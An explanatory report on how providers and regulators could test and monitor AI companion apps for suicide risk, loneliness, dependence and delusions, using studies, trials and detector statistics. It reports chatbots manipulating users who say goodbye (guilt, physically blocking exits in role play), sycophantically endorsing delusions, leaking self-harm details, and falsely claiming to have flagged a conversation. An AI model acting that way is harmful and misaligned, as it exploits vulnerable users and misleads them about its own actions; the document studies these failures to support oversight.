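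Memory is harder to test, and most studies leave it out. Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed the chatbots through the developer interface, which bypasses the product's memory, system prompt and filters. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, came closer to real use by building a role-play platform with long-term memory, which 102 adults used daily for a week. Among participants who were more depressed, lonely or socially anxious, flagged content appeared at less predictable times and lasted for less predictable periods, so a single test session could easily miss it. The provider of the example app could build up weeks of intimate history on a set of test accounts and run the crisis test on those as well as on new ones.

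Memory can also protect people. OpenAI's card describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. A test that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones would not measure the benefit of such a feature.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Once a chatbot has agreed that a user is a burden to their family, that agreement becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes similar replies more likely.

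Weilnhammer and colleagues found this pattern in 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. Their simulated users included people with psychosis and mania, which MIRROR-Eval does not cover. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, and fastest with those two groups. The researchers then took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the chatbot continue. Its replies remained about 0.4 points less concerning on a ten-point scale for the next five turns. This improvement is small, but it is good evidence that one bad reply makes the next more likely.

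The study does not isolate the effect of conversation length, because the researchers instructed the simulated user to provoke a failure, and the pressure probably grew as the conversation went on. A provider could test the effect of length alone by inserting the same crisis message at turns 1, 50 and 500 of otherwise ordinary conversations and comparing the replies.

Anthropic's results are similar. Without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a harmless reply to 98.8% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm, but it scored 63% in multi-turn conversations. Some of that gap must come from the multi-turn test being harder and having a stricter standard. Anthropic also tested whether the model would take an early sign of distress, such as a lost job, into account when the user later asked an apparently innocent question that could draw out information about a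 method of suicide or self-harm. Sonnet 5 noticed the risk about as often as its predecessor, but it acted on it less consistently and gave away relevant details more often. The claude.ai system prompt reduced the problem.

Filters outside the model can also fail over the course of a conversation. In one MIRROR-Eval conversation, Character.AI's content filter didn't interrupt until turn 18, after the user had been describing a suicide plan for most of the conversation. The character resumed where it had left off at turn 19, but a test of the filter alone would have recorded a success.

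Even a 20-turn test is short for a companion app, whose users may exchange thousands of messages over several months. A claim based on tests of this length should cover only conversations that are equally short.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Manipulation is easier to test than crisis handling when it happens at a predictable moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

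They then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user chatted for four exchanges and then wrote that it was leaving. Two of the researchers read each app's reply and looked for six tactics, including guilt ("I exist solely for you"), hints of something interesting still to come, and role play in which the character physically stops the user from leaving.

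| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The average across all six apps is 31%. Flourish's result matters more to a safety case than either average because it suggests that a companion app can let people leave politely. A provider whose app pressures users to stay would find it hard to argue that it had no practicable alternative.

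The two readers agreed almost perfectly, unlike clinicians who score crisis conversations. The tactics also prolong conversations. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people who received a teasing hint after saying goodbye sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.2 after a neutral farewell. Greater enjoyment did not explain the difference.

The researchers used a fresh chat or a new account each time, so the rates apply to users with little or no history with the app. The rates may be higher or lower for someone who has used it for a year.

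### How many tests are enough

Flourish passed all 200 of its goodbye tests, but its true failure rate need not be zero. If each reply has a probability *p* of being manipulative, the probability that *n* independent replies are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For Flourish the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%.

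The same rule applies to crisis conversations. The figure of 1,000 a week assumed so far for the example app may be too low, since OpenAI's report of about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week expressing suicidal plans or intent, which Bentley and colleagues cite, would mean roughly 1,500 in every million users. At 1,500 crisis conversations a week, clean test records would leave room for the following:

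| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate | Bad responses a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,170 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 234 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 8 |

A provider that reports 1,000 tests without a failure has not ruled out four or five bad responses a week. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to almost 0.5%.

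These limits assume a judge that never misses a failure. If the judge catches only 77% of failures, the lowest figure in the VERA-MH study, the limit becomes 3/(0.77 × *n*), and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 39,000 tests with no detected failures. This formula also assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it always overlooks one kind of bad reply, more tests will not reveal it.

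The tests must also be independent, and repeated runs of one persona are not. MIRROR-Eval's 960 conversations contain only 12 combinations of persona and stage. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each simulated user against each chatbot three times and found a correlation of 0.75 between the scores from repeated runs. Some of that correlation reflects differences between chatbots, so it would probably be lower for a single app. But at 0.75, 100 personas run ten times each would count as only about 130 independent tests, and finding no failures would put an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. Writing new personas takes longer than rerunning old ones, but it provides much more evidence.

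The most damaging error is testing conversations that differ from real use. Suppose that all 1,000 test users say plainly that they want to die, and the example app passes every time. But 600 of the 1,500 real users in crisis each week only hint at it, and the app mishandles 5% of those conversations. That makes 30 bad responses a week, over six times the limit suggested by the test, and another 30,000 tests of plain statements would not reveal any of them. The provider has to show that its test conversations resemble real ones in how openly people speak, how long they have been talking, which characters they use and what the app remembers about them. Otherwise the 3/*n* limit applies only to the simulated users.

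Real conversations avoid this problem, but they accumulate slowly. The example app would have about 19,500 crisis conversations over the three months that its main claim covers. If expert reviewers read all of them and found no bad responses, and nobody had updated the model during those months, the provider could claim a failure rate below about 1 in 6,500.

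## Evidence of what happens to users

A safety case also needs outcome evidence, which shows what happens to the people who use the product. Even a very low rate of bad replies doesn't show this. The widower who spends his evenings with the example app might receive only kind, sensible replies and still lose touch with his sister.

Users' distress can also make the app look more harmful than it is. Some of the example app's users would die by suicide even if the app had no effect. If they had confided in the chatbot, their families would understandably suspect that it played a part. The conversations might show that the chatbot behaved badly, but they can't show whether the user would have lived if they had never used it.

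### Does the loneliness come first?

Lonely people may seek out companion apps, the apps may make them lonelier, or both. It is hard to tell which from a survey. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. People who used it mainly for companionship tended to have fewer close friends and relatives, and they reported lower well-being than other users. The gap in well-being was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. The paper suggests that heavy use may build a habit of turning to the chatbot instead of people, or that unhappy people may use it more.

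Surveying the same people twice can show what changed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who stayed closely involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after accounting for how they had felt at the start. But the follow-up survey measured involvement, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Involvement at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. The study also lost almost two-thirds of its original participants.

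The psychologists Folk and Dunn had better data on timing. They followed more than 2,000 people for a year, according to the news site 404 Media. People who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterward, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use each contribute to the other. However, PsyPost reports that on a broader measure of social connection, isolation predicted later chatbot use but chatbot use did not predict later isolation. A third factor, such as worsening depression, could also drive both.

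### What the randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, people are assigned to treatments by chance, so the groups should be equally lonely at the start and a later difference probably comes from the treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more emotional one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

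Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to talk, so, as in a survey, the extra use may not have caused these differences.

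Two versions of the paper also report different effects of the assigned conditions. One reports that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because the voice chatbots led people to talk for longer. The other, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any condition. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots make people lonely.

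De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the goodbye study, reported more hopeful results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Over seven days, participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, and the researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, which may have left out those who benefited least from the chatbot.

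A Canadian trial had a less favorable result for chatbots. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

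*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no better or worse.

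Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern that resembles early dependence, in which someone wants the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. If that rate carried over to the example app, choosing the warm style would produce the pattern in about 43,000 more users. The pattern is a statistical profile, well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

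Two trials from 2026 looked at people's relationships with each other. One of them, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), had 1,364 participants, including a group with no chatbot. The others discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those whose chatbot consistently took their side rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different.

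Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by taking chatbots away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The difference remained two weeks after the break ended. Some participants said they asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

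Uneven dropout weakens this result, since 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. Participants also knew which group they were in. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial may provide little evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a partner.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from when the researchers measured loneliness, since a chatbot can apparently relieve it briefly without reducing it in the long run. De Freitas and colleagues asked people straight after a conversation, while the Canadian researchers looked for a change after two weeks. Kirk and colleagues measured both immediate and longer-term effects in one trial. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month and left no lasting gain in emotional health.

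The choice of comparison also matters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the Canadian students had met their texting partners briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, both of which would have favoured the human partners.

Some longer studies found benefits, so a study's length explains less than one might expect. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a five-month study of severely lonely Chinese students in which loneliness fell more among those who used Replika than in a comparison group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the wellness app that passed every goodbye test. Over a semester, loneliness fell faster among students who were given the app than in the control group. The Chinese students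 had more room to improve than most people. Flourish's designers built it to improve well-being, so a provider that sells romantic chatbots can't cite the trial as evidence for its own product.

The most important difference between the trials and the Character.AI surveys may be who took part. The trials mostly recruited people with no attachment to a companion app and asked for a few minutes of use a day. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion app. The surveys reached people who had chosen Character.AI and often made it part of their lives. None of these trials randomly assigned heavy, long-term users of companion apps to stop or continue, though those are the users a provider most needs to know about.

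### How a chatbot might feed a delusion

Delusions are rarer than loneliness and harder to measure, but much more dangerous, and most of the evidence about them comes from theory and individual cases. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are watching him. The chatbot tends to agree, because its developers trained it partly on ratings from people, who like agreement. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a stronger version of the suspicion, and the chatbot's next reply goes further. Meanwhile, the user may see less of the friends who would have doubted him.

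To test the loop, the researchers ran 300 short conversations between two copies of a language model, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia. Each copy's paranoia made the other more paranoid. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) adds a mathematical model in which flattery alone can make even a perfectly rational user confident in false beliefs. Both results show that the loop is possible, but they can't show how often it happens because neither involved a real person.

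*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these logs were sycophantic, and that conversations tended to continue after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. But all 19 users had already come to harm, and without logs from similar people who stayed well, nobody can tell how unusual this sycophancy was.

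Case reports show how hard it is to separate the chatbot from everything else:

- A man in his thirties became manic after using drugs. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, classify the episode as caused by the substance.
- A 19-year-old already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, according to Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*.
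- A 13-year-old girl exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she arrived in hospital with delusions. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, and doctors looked for a physical cause, as Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports.

Doctors find such cases more convincing if the symptoms stop when the patient gives up the suspected cause and return when the patient resumes it. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* reports that mania linked to antibiotics returned in all five patients who took the drug again. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a patient who relapsed after going back to one. According to Augustin and colleagues' review, however, that patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so either change could have caused the relapse. Even a perfect case of this kind would show only that harm can happen, not how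 often.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have triggered or worsened psychosis (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). The chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and to have set off new symptoms in a healthy person in only three. A similar Danish search found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened (Aarhus University, *New research*). These counts are probably too low, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots. They also depend on doctors' impressions of what caused the symptoms.

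These findings are reasonable evidence that chatbots make some delusions worse, but weak evidence that they start delusions in healthy people. This distinction is of limited use to a provider, because 17 of the 28 American patients were having their first psychotic episode. An app that protected only users who disclosed a diagnosis would have missed most of them.

### What no ordinary trial can settle

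The main claim for the example app is about suicide and serious injury, and the obvious way to test it is a trial that counts deaths. Suppose the app raises the suicide rate by 20%, from the American average of about 14 per 100,000 people a year to 16.8. The number of person-years needed in each arm of the trial is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly risks without and with the app. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.00014 and *p*₂ = 0.000168, *n* is about 3.1 million. The trial would compare about 431 deaths in one arm with 517 in the other.

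The example app has a million users. Even if all of them took part, the trial would last more than six years, and the provider would have to withhold the app from half of them and leave it unchanged for the rest. Larger effects and groups at higher risk require fewer people, but still far more than any of the trials described above:

| Suicides per 100,000 a year without the app | Increase to detect | Person-years in each arm |
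|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20% | 3.1 million |
| 14 | 100% | 168,000 |
| 140 | 20% | 308,000 |

Tracking the total number of suicides would not work either. About 35 of the million users would die by suicide in any three months, and ordinary variation in that number would hide the nine additional deaths that the main claim allows.

### What can stand in for such a trial

A provider can measure a more common precursor to the harm, such as suicidal thoughts, using a questionnaire validated against clinical judgement. If 5% of users report such thoughts in a given month, a trial needs only about 8,100 people in each arm to detect a rise to 6%. But most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and an app could reduce such thoughts on average while giving a few users the encouragement or the method they lacked. A good result on one measure can coexist with serious harm on another. In one trial,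 the painkiller Vioxx protected patients' stomachs, but patients taking it also had more heart attacks.

Providers can also learn from their own updates through a staged rollout, in which they give a random share of users the new version first and compare them with everyone else. This takes little extra work and involves real users. However, it compares only two versions of the app, so if both are equally harmful, the provider will see no difference. The change may itself upset people who were attached to the old character, a problem that *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines. A safer version could therefore look worse for the first few weeks. Including new users, who have no earlier character to miss, would help separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the change.

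A feature-level experiment varies one part of the design, such as how warmly the chatbot speaks or whether it sends notifications. It can identify what to fix, unlike a trial of the whole app. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot and weaker with the warmest, so a provider should test several levels of a feature. Features also interact. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, one additional person in every 11 developed the dependence-like pattern, instead of one in 23. A provider that tested each feature separately could therefore approve a combination that is worse than any of the features alone.

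Finally, with users' consent, a provider could link their accounts to health and death records. This would capture real suicide attempts, including those of people who had deleted the app. But comparing heavy users with light ones could mislead, because people who choose to use the app heavily may differ in other ways, and users who consent may differ from those who don't. Linking the records of users in a randomised rollout would solve the first problem, but there would still be few attempts to analyse. Linking would also give the company access to both intimate conversations and medical histories, so an independent research body should hold the linked data.

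### What to ask of a provider

A regulator can reasonably ask a provider for a randomised trial of its app's effects on loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people, but not for proof that the app causes no suicides. The provider of the example app could recruit 10,000 adults who want to join, give half of them access at once and ask the others to wait three months, the period its main claim covers. Even if a fifth dropped out, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, smaller than the one Zhao and colleagues found. The provider would need to record whether people on the waiting list used a rival app.

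The provider should publish its trial plan in advance, including the largest worsening it would accept, and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a trial of 50 people would almost always produce one. Kirk and colleagues' estimate for emotional health is informative because its interval ran only from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The provider should also report how many people dropped out of each arm and give separate results for those who were lonely or depressed at the start.

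Studying new users can't show the effects of years of attachment, so the provider should also pay a random sample of established users to take a break, and support anyone who finds it distressing. Zhao and colleagues paid participants $80 each for a two-week break. At that rate, a study of 1,000 users would cost $80,000 in payments, and a company with a million users would struggle to argue that this is grossly disproportionate.

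The provider should state how large an effect on suicide its evidence could have missed. Even a year-long experiment on all million users, half with the app and half without, would probably miss an increase of less than about 50%. Across a million users, a 50% increase could mean some 70 additional deaths a year. Because evidence from user outcomes can't rule out increases nearly that large, the provider also has to present evidence of how the chatbot behaves in crisis conversations and argue why better replies should mean fewer deaths.

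## Monitoring after release

Once an app is live, its provider can count how often harmful conversations occur, but only if it checks for them. When some ChatGPT users began losing touch with reality in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, covert foreign propaganda and child exploitation. Nobody was yet looking for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

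### What to count

A provider should keep at least five counts:

- crisis conversations, which an automated detector picks out
- harmful replies, in a random sample of conversations that experts read
- complaints from users, families and clinicians, sorted by type of harm
- serious incidents, such as deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, whether or not the app seems to be the cause
- suspected minors, and what the provider did about each one.

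The random sample matters because complaints come only from people who noticed that something was wrong. A user whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed may be pleased with it and see no reason to complain.

Most counts also need a comparison. In its first report on teenage users, OpenAI said that nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an account of a Reuters story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some of them would have stopped anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from a random group.

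A low count can also mean that the detector is not working. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to move users automatically into a teenage version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Common Sense Media's research arm tested this with accounts registered to adults. The testers told ChatGPT they were 13, and the chatbot acknowledged it, but the accounts never switched over many days of testing, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. A provider can use similar test accounts to correct its own figures. If the example app flags 1,000 minors, and the tests show that it catches one minor in five, the true number is probably closer to 5,000.

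### How common crises are

The best-known prevalence figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | In the example app |
|---|---|---|---|
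| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1,500 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1,500 |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It then used a detection system to apply them to real traffic. The groups overlap because one person can show signs of several problems. The 1,500 weekly crisis conversations assumed for the example app cover only the first row, so including psychosis and mania could raise the number of users in crisis to as many as 2,200.

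These estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, and nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error because it did not publish the detector's error rates. ChatGPT users may also differ from people who choose an app for companionship, so a provider should replace these rates with its own as soon as it can.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This does not validate the estimates of how many users are in crisis. The agreement is also weaker than it sounds, since two people labelling replies by coin toss would agree half the time. A provider that counts harmful replies should therefore have two clinicians read each conversation and a third settle disagreements, because otherwise the measured rate may change when the reviewers change.

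OpenAI estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it did not publish the rate that remained. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Among 1.2 million users, the remaining rate would affect 42,000 people a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, but that figure appears to come from a test of deliberately difficult conversations, in which 91% of replies met OpenAI's standard, so it is a poor measure of ordinary use. A safety case needs the absolute rate of bad replies in a random sample of real crisis conversations.

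OpenAI's main 2026 post on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes new safeguards but gives no new prevalence rates. By September, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, about 1.5 million users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

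### What a detector gets wrong

Suppose the example app's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the users who are in crisis, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. In a week it would produce these results:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
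| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are in crisis. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but so many people are not in crisis that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

The provider cannot simply report the number of flagged users as the number in crisis, because that would be more than seven times too high. It can correct the figure if it knows the detector's error rates:

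true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.15%, which is about 1,500 users. But a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the real rate were 1.1% and the provider still used 1%, the formula would give 0.26%, or about 2,600 users. A provider could therefore report a surge or a fall in suicidal users when only the detector had changed.

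A stricter detector would reduce false alarms but miss more people. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 1,000. If sensitivity then fell to 70%, the number of people missed would triple, from 150 to 450. The right setting depends on what happens after a flag. If the app only replies more carefully and displays a hotline number, a false alarm may briefly irritate a horror writer. If the app calls the police, the original setting would send them to almost 10,000 people a week who were not in crisis.

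Human review is a middle option between these extremes, but false alarms make it expensive. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 11,335 flagged users would take about 80 full-time clinicians. The provider would need to do a quicker first reading or review only the highest-scoring cases. But scores are an imperfect guide, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe a message is.

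OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that takes stronger action as it becomes more certain that a user is at risk. An adult user chooses a friend or relative in advance. If the detector finds a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and only they can approve an alert, which contains no transcript. The design avoids most needless alerts, but it helps only people who signed up and needs enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

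Flagging a message protects the user only if someone acts on the flag. The Raines' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. A provider should therefore test the whole chain, from the message to the person who is supposed to respond. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested alerts to parents this way. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even on OpenAI's account, a parent who links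 a child's phone on the evening of a crisis may get no warning that night, and a safety case would have to include that gap.

The 150 users the detector misses are harder to study. They make up about one in 6,600 unflagged users, so reading random conversations would turn up almost none of them. The provider can sample heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold and run test accounts with scripted crises. Neither method will reliably find a kind of distress nobody has anticipated, which is one reason to keep listening to complaints.

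### Who reads the conversations

Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe no person is listening. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that under a ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data must tell users. The people reading the messages were not looking for users in crisis, but a user who learns that strangers read intimate chats may not care why. Some will stop confiding, and others will only hint at their problems, which makes a crisis harder to detect.

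Software can do much of the monitoring. OpenAI has described AI judges that review millions of conversations for bad replies, including some problems that users did not seem to notice. This means people read fewer conversations, but the judges make the errors described earlier, so someone still has to check their work. ChatGPT also keeps what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes about warning signs that a model writes for use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluation, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how the chatbot treats that person for as long as the note is kept.

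Outsiders can learn how people use a chatbot without reading the transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, and Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. A companion app provider could do the same to make test conversations more like real ones.

Some human reading is still necessary, because without it the provider cannot know how often its detector and its judges are wrong. Suppose clinicians read a random 300 of the example app's 1,500 crisis conversations each week. They would see conversations from 0.03% of all users, but from one in five of those who were suicidal, which is a serious intrusion on people in crisis. It is defensible if the provider explains the practice in plain words before a user's first conversation, removes names, records who opened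 each transcript, and bars any other use of the material, including training and advertising. A provider that finds these conditions too burdensome should not run the sample, but it then has no basis for claiming a low rate of harmful replies.

### Finding a signal in complaints

Complaints are useful only if they reach the company and someone reads them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and received one response, which did not address the harmful replies, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A chatbot can also mislead people about whether a complaint has been made. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a man in a delusional spiral that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). The button for reporting harm should therefore be outside the conversation and send a receipt.

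One company's complaints cannot show whether its app is unusual. Some providers have given report counts to Australia's online safety regulator, but a count alone is hard to interpret. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects to them, but the regulators usually don't know how many cases went unreported or how many people took the drug. They therefore compare the mix of reports for each drug. If liver complaints make up a much larger share of one drug's reports than is usual for other drugs, someone should investigate.

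Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied this idea to the Yellow Card database, which holds Britain's voluntary reports. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports about companion apps. Of these, 200 concern one app, and 30 of them involve self-harm. The other 1,800 concern all the other apps, and 60 of them involve self-harm. The proportional reporting ratio is

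PRR = (30 / 200) / (60 / 1,800) = 15% / 3.33% = 4.5

Self-harm makes up 4.5 times as large a share of this app's reports as of the others' (a PRR of 4.5). Regulators and researchers then check whether chance could explain the result. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses typical criteria: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance. Here it is about 57 and the confidence interval is 3.0 to 6.8, so the result easily qualifies as a signal.

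A signal is a reason to investigate, but it does not mean that the app's users are 4.5 times as likely to harm themselves. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that such measures cannot estimate a risk or establish a cause. The app may attract more people who were already depressed.

Under-reporting distorts the ratio when it affects some kinds of harm more than others. If the app's users reported only half of all problems, the counts would fall to 15 among 100 and the ratio would stay at 4.5. But a death is less likely to be reported than a billing error, because the user cannot complain and the family may never learn about the app. An app whose users hide it from their families could therefore look safer than it is.

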